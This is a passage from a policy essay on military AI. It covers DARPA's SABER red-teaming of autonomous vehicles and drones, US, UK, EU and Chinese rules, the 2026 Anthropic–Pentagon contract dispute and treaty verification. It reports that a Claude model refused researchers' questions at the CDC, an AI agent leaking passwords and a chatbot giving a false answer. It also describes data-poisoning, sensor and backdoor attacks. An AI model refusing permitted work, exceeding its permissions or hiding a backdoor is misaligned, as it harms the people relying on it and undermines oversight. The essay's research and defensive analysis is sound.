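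The plan has four stages over 24 months. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months attacking self-driving ground vehicles in four exercises, then repeats the work with drones and writes up its methods. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the process that prepares the training data.

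The exercises should be harder for the attackers than most laboratory tests. The ground vehicles carry colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and the drones carry colour and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team has to consider several sensors, and the organisers will give it different amounts of information about the target to see how much that matters. The results could help settle what an enemy can achieve without a copy of the model.

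Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop attack techniques and tools for the programme. No results from the exercises appear to be public. The Pentagon may have good reason to keep the details secret, since a list of successful attacks would help an enemy, but the crews who operate these machines will need to know which attacks worked.

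## Which laws, policies and contracts apply?

Most engineering safeguards cost money or reduce a system's range or speed, so armies may leave them out unless a rule requires them. American rules against leaks are fairly specific, but those on control leave much to officials' judgement. British and European Union rules cover some of the gaps, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva gave themselves until 2028 to work on one.

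### American rules on control

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander could meet the requirement by deciding where and when to launch a drone that then picks its own targets.

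The Pentagon's testing requirements are more concrete. A weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request instructions from its operator. One way to meet this requirement would be to make permission to attack expire when the radio link fails. The Pentagon must also retest a weapon if its behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning. Operators need displays they can understand and training in the system's limits, which Patriot's crews did not get before the 2003 war.

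Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected generally don't need the review.

The directive doesn't cover cyber tools, unarmed aircraft, mines or software that isn't part of a weapon. The analyst whose chatbot misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo therefore broke none of its rules. The directive also wouldn't apply to an AI agent that attacked a hospital's computers by mistake. The Pentagon applies its strictest review to weapons that are still rare, but not to the decision-support systems its staff use every day.

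The 2023 version was still in force in the spring of 2026. It is a policy, not a law, so a defense secretary can rewrite it but must tell Congress within 30 days. Congress also requires a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, and the defense act for fiscal year 2026 added a duty to report waivers. These duties let Congress find out what the Pentagon has approved, but don't let it stop a particular weapon in time.

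Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 left the directive in place but changed the terms for suppliers. He ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He also wanted new commercial models in military service within 30 days of their public release. At 50 trials a day, testers could run 1,500 in that time. Even if a model passed them all, testers could be 95% confident only that its failure rate was below about 0.2%.

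### American rules on leaks

A company that keeps sensitive defence information on its own unclassified computers must meet 110 security requirements, such as restricting access and keeping logs. Its contract also requires it to report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovery and to preserve copies of the affected systems for 90 days. It must report an incident even if the harm is only potential, so it can't wait for proof that someone stole data.

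The 72 hours start when the company discovers the incident, so it can still report on time even if an agent sends out passwords for two months before anyone notices. The reporting duty mainly covers systems that contractors own or run, which may be why it is unclear whether it applied to the Pentagon system in the alleged Accenture leak. It also covers only cyber incidents, so it does not apply when a drone attacks the wrong truck because of a bad model or when an analyst believes a chatbot's false answer.

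Congress dealt with AI more directly in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. It told the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on threats that include model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection and attacks through suppliers. It also called for security requirements for AI suppliers. These provisions address leaks and takeovers. The act also set up a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models, which could help with malfunctions if the team tests models' behaviour in operations as well as their security. Nominal control gets the least attention in all these rules, since an army can satisfy them without measuring how long a reviewer spends on a target.

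### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Contracts can also limit military AI. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether a supplier may set such limits. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

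On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was indispensable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February.

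The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The following morning Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

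Anthropic sued in California over one law and in Washington, D.C., over the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin soon suspended the measures, and on 27 August she ruled that the designation and the wider ban were unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, without first giving the company a chance to respond. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage one.

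Lin's ruling also finds that once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Michael had warned in March that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, but a week later he no longer made that claim. The government's lawyers came to rely instead on the risk that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

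The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by a vote of two to one.

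According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, the majority found the Pentagon's concern reasonable because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The same events look less serious in Lin's ruling. According to the ruling, the refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also asked about Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

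The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they apply laws with different wording. The Washington majority accepted that the law in Lin's case requires a bad motive but held that the law before it does not. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. The rulings do conflict, however, on why Hegseth acted. The majority found that he was responding to the failed contract talks and not to Anthropic's public criticism, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

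On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split vote and the California ruling also make a rehearing more likely than usual.

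The designation stands for now. In September Vincent reported that the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Contractors may have to disclose where they use Claude in Pentagon work and stop using it if told to. Other parts of the government can still buy from Anthropic. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted public-sector security teams could now use Anthropic's cyber model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on Amazon's US government cloud.

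### Who should limit a military model?

The government's best argument is about accountability for war. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither has that power over a software company. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to respond. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter technology is an operational risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage.

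If a model refused an order in the middle of an operation, that would be a loss of control, but Anthropic's two limits were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing. It also couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. An army can plan around limits it knows in advance by using another model for those tasks. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with a transfer, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The risk of a refusal is therefore a much better reason to replace Claude than to punish Anthropic.

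Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. If so, the Pentagon would have had a stronger practical complaint, but Lin's account of the negotiations includes only the two remaining restrictions.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. American policy permits autonomous weapons that pass the Pentagon's review, so if Anthropic had promised to allow all lawful uses, Claude could have been used in one. The break-ins during the company's own tests support its argument.

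The argument for the surveillance limit is different. Anthropic worried mainly that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, a service could legally buy location records on millions of people and have a model summarize each person's life. A more reliable model would make this easier, so better engineering would not resolve this concern. Anthropic also warned that Claude might malfunction by collecting more information about Americans than its user intended.

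At the hearing in May, two of the Washington judges cited AI's unpredictability as a reason to defer to the Pentagon, and Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models. If unpredictability is a reason to exclude Claude from military systems, it is also a reason to keep its replacements away from weapons, which is close to what Anthropic requested.

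OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon contain similar limits. In July the company said the contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei had called the protections in OpenAI's original deal "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he runs a competitor and had just lost the Pentagon's business. A ban on directing autonomous weapons could restrict very little if the Pentagon alone decides which weapons are autonomous. The dispute may therefore have been as much about who interprets the limits as about what the limits are.

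The Pentagon seems right that a company shouldn't have final authority over lawful operations, which is a good reason for Congress to write the limits. Limits set by law would apply to every supplier and stay in force when the contractor changes. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Until Congress acts, punishing a supplier for its terms may discourage others from proposing any. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national-security officials made this argument to the appeals court.

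### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's main policy, JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, is broader than Directive 3000.09. It applies to AI throughout British defence, including decision-support and office software. Project teams must assess the ethical and safety risks over a system's whole life, name the people responsible for it and send the riskiest projects to more senior officials for approval. British policy also calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons, a phrase about as flexible as the American one. The government says it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any.

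A British system like Lavender would therefore fall under JSP 936 from the start, whereas Directive 3000.09 would apply only if the software were part of a weapon. But JSP 936 is also an internal policy. The ministry checks its own compliance, and a person whom the software wrongly marks as a fighter can't rely on the policy in court as if it were a statute.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. If a police force adopts a recognition system that a company built for an army, the police use falls under the Act, even if the company calls the product military.

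The EU AI Act generally prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places, except to search for particular victims or missing people, prevent serious and imminent threats, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. Police need permission from a judge or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, which limits the amount of face data that could be stolen.

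One of the Act's later rules tries to prevent nominal control by requiring two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote recognition system before anyone acts on it. National law can exempt police from this requirement where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The rule also doesn't require the two people to use different evidence, so the second check adds little if both look at the same blurred picture.

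A separate EU law on police data requires police forces to report a breach to the data-protection authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. European police therefore have binding rules on both leaks and control. These laws mostly don't cover European intelligence services, even though they may hold more sensitive records.

China says it supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it described these as lethal weapons that work without any human control, can't be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately and can teach themselves to exceed what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a drone that searches for tanks for six hours but has an off switch would not meet this definition, so China could support the ban without giving up much. Its position on nuclear weapons is clearer.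 In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use them, though neither side offered a way to verify this.

### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The 128 countries that have ratified it decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

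In 2023 the states that are party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The group reported in September 2026. Drafts it discussed before then would prohibit weapons that nobody can use in accordance with the laws of war, and limit where, for how long and against what targets others could be used. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the treaty's review conference in November start negotiations on rules.

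Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules as the conference opened. Both have long argued that existing law is enough. In 2025, both voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that more than 150 countries supported.

On 21 November the conference agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, which could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, instead of starting the negotiations the seven countries wanted. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the outcome as a softened agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to begin in 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called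 the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could take a more pessimistic view. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

The countries that want a treaty could leave this forum and negotiate by majority vote. In the 1990s, governments similarly went outside the convention to ban anti-personnel land mines. More than 160 countries joined that ban and many destroyed their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Since 2025, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left it because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise bind mostly the countries least likely to build them.

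### Is existing law enough?

Existing law applies to a strike by an autonomous weapon. Commanders must not attack civilians or use weapons they can't direct at a military target, and they must take feasible precautions to avoid harming people nearby. The United States argues that these rules work for any technology and that a ban might stop armies from developing safer weapons. It told the Geneva talks in 2018 that autonomy could help a munition deactivate itself after missing its target, or warn soldiers about civilians they hadn't noticed. An uncrewed vehicle can also hold its fire when soldiers might shoot, because it has no crew who could be killed.

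The Red Cross thinks the existing rules need binding additions. Its main concern is that the person who launches an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will attack, or when and where, and so can't judge whether a particular strike would kill too many civilians. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. It would let the rest target only objects that are military by nature, limit the area and duration of their use, and require that a person can intervene.

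Suppose an army sends a drone to search a city for rocket launchers for six hours, and the drone destroys a bus. Under existing law, investigators would ask what the commander knew and whether the decision was reasonable. If the drone had passed its tests and the fault was new, perhaps nobody would be legally responsible. Under a rule that limits such searches to 15 minutes in an area without civilians, launching the drone would itself be unlawful, and the commander would know this beforehand.

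A fixed limit will sometimes prevent a good use of a weapon. It might keep an army from using an accurate drone in a town where the alternative is artillery. The American claim that autonomy reduces harm may prove right for some weapons, but confirming it requires error rates from real operations, and armies have published almost none. The Red Cross proposal can allow missile defences on ships, which fire at objects in a small area under a crew's supervision. The case for binding limits is strongest for weapons that search a wide area for many hours, because the person who launches them knows least about what they will hit.

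### Reporting failures and testing independently

An army can learn from AI failures only if people report them. The 72-hour reporting duty is a useful model because it has a deadline and doesn't require proof of harm. A similar rule for loss of control could cover an agent that exceeds its permissions, a weapon that keeps attacking after a stop order, and a false target that staff catch at the last moment. Close calls like the boarding of the Chinese ship would matter most, because they reveal the same weaknesses as disasters without anyone dying.

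People will hide close calls if reporting them ends a career or a contract. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and they usually avoid a penalty if the violation was accidental. A military version would have to be secret, but the Pentagon could still send each lesson to every unit and supplier that uses the same model, and publish yearly totals. A rise in reports in the first year would probably mean that staff were being more honest, so officials shouldn't treat it as a failure.

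Testing needs similar independence, because the people who build a weapon want it to pass. The Pentagon has an operational test office that reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary, but in May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff by about half. Outside cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new version of Claude before using it, and Anthropic didn't supervise the tests. Lin noted that the government hadn't explained why these tests would miss a sabotaged model. They could miss one because a backdoor can stay hidden until its trigger appears, but that is true of every supplier's models.

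Testers also need the power to delay a system until its faults are fixed. Organisations in Anthropic's pilot programme for its cyber model reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, but unwire.hk notes that the company hasn't published how many were fixed. A rule that required only testing could leave the Pentagon with many known but unrepaired faults.

### Confidence-building between rivals

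Governments that can't agree on a treaty may still agree on how to avoid accidents. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It barred simulated attacks on the other side's ships, set signals for manoeuvres and provided for regular meetings to discuss incidents. It didn't limit the number of ships or require inspections.

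Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Two navies that patrol the same strait could agree that their drones will keep a certain distance apart, won't lock weapons radars on each other, and will be marked as uncrewed. They could also agree to keep armed drones out of some areas. Each navy could see whether the other's drones kept their distance, so neither would have to reveal its software. The agreement would make two automated systems less likely to provoke each other, as long as neither side wanted a fight.

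Countries agree more readily to broader promises, though these are harder to apply. More than 50 have endorsed a non-binding American declaration of 2023 on responsible military AI, which calls for testing, training and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Exchanges of technical information go further but create their own risk of leaks. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official who now works for OpenAI, advised American negotiators to consider what China would give in return for anything they share, Broadband Breakfast reports. Procedures for stopping a runaway drone are probably safe to discuss, but the conditions in which its recognition model fails are not, because an enemy could exploit them.

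### How could anyone verify compliance?

Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite photographs, but photographs don't show whether a drone's software requires an operator to approve each target. A drone that requires approval may have the same camera, engine and warhead as one that doesn't, and a technician can remove the requirement with a software update that takes minutes. Watching the drones in flight may not reveal the difference either, since both may fly the final approach by themselves.

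Inspectors could examine the software. Suppose 50 of a country's 1,000 drones run a forbidden program. If inspectors read the memory of 60 drones chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50. But no army wants foreigners to read its targeting software, because that would show them how to defeat its drones. The army could instead give inspectors a *hash* of the approved program, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. The inspectors could then check each drone's hash without reading the software. A match would show that the drone runs the program the army registered, but not what the program does. The army could also load a different program after the inspectors left.

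Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, who campaign for a ban, proposed in 2013 that armies keep sealed records of each attack. The weapon would store its video, the operator's order and the time, and the army would immediately give an international body a hash of the file. If someone later alleged an illegal attack, the army could produce the record, and the hash would show whether anyone had changed it since. This could clear an army of a false accusation without exposing its other operations. The scheme would not prove that the original record was true or that the operator had done more than click "approve", and an army could fail to register an attack at all.

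Limits on hardware are easier to check than limits on software. Inspectors can see how many missiles a drone carries and estimate how long it can fly. They can also see whether it has a radio receiver, which it needs for anyone to recall it. Such limits would reduce the harm a faulty weapon could do, whatever software it ran. But they would also restrict drones that people control, so armies may resist them.

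Governments have sometimes accepted bans they couldn't verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. The convention still gave other countries a legal reason to end their programmes, and today no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to sustain, because armies already find autonomy useful against jamming. A country that relied on its rival's word would also need to be able to defend itself if the rival updated its drones to operate autonomously.
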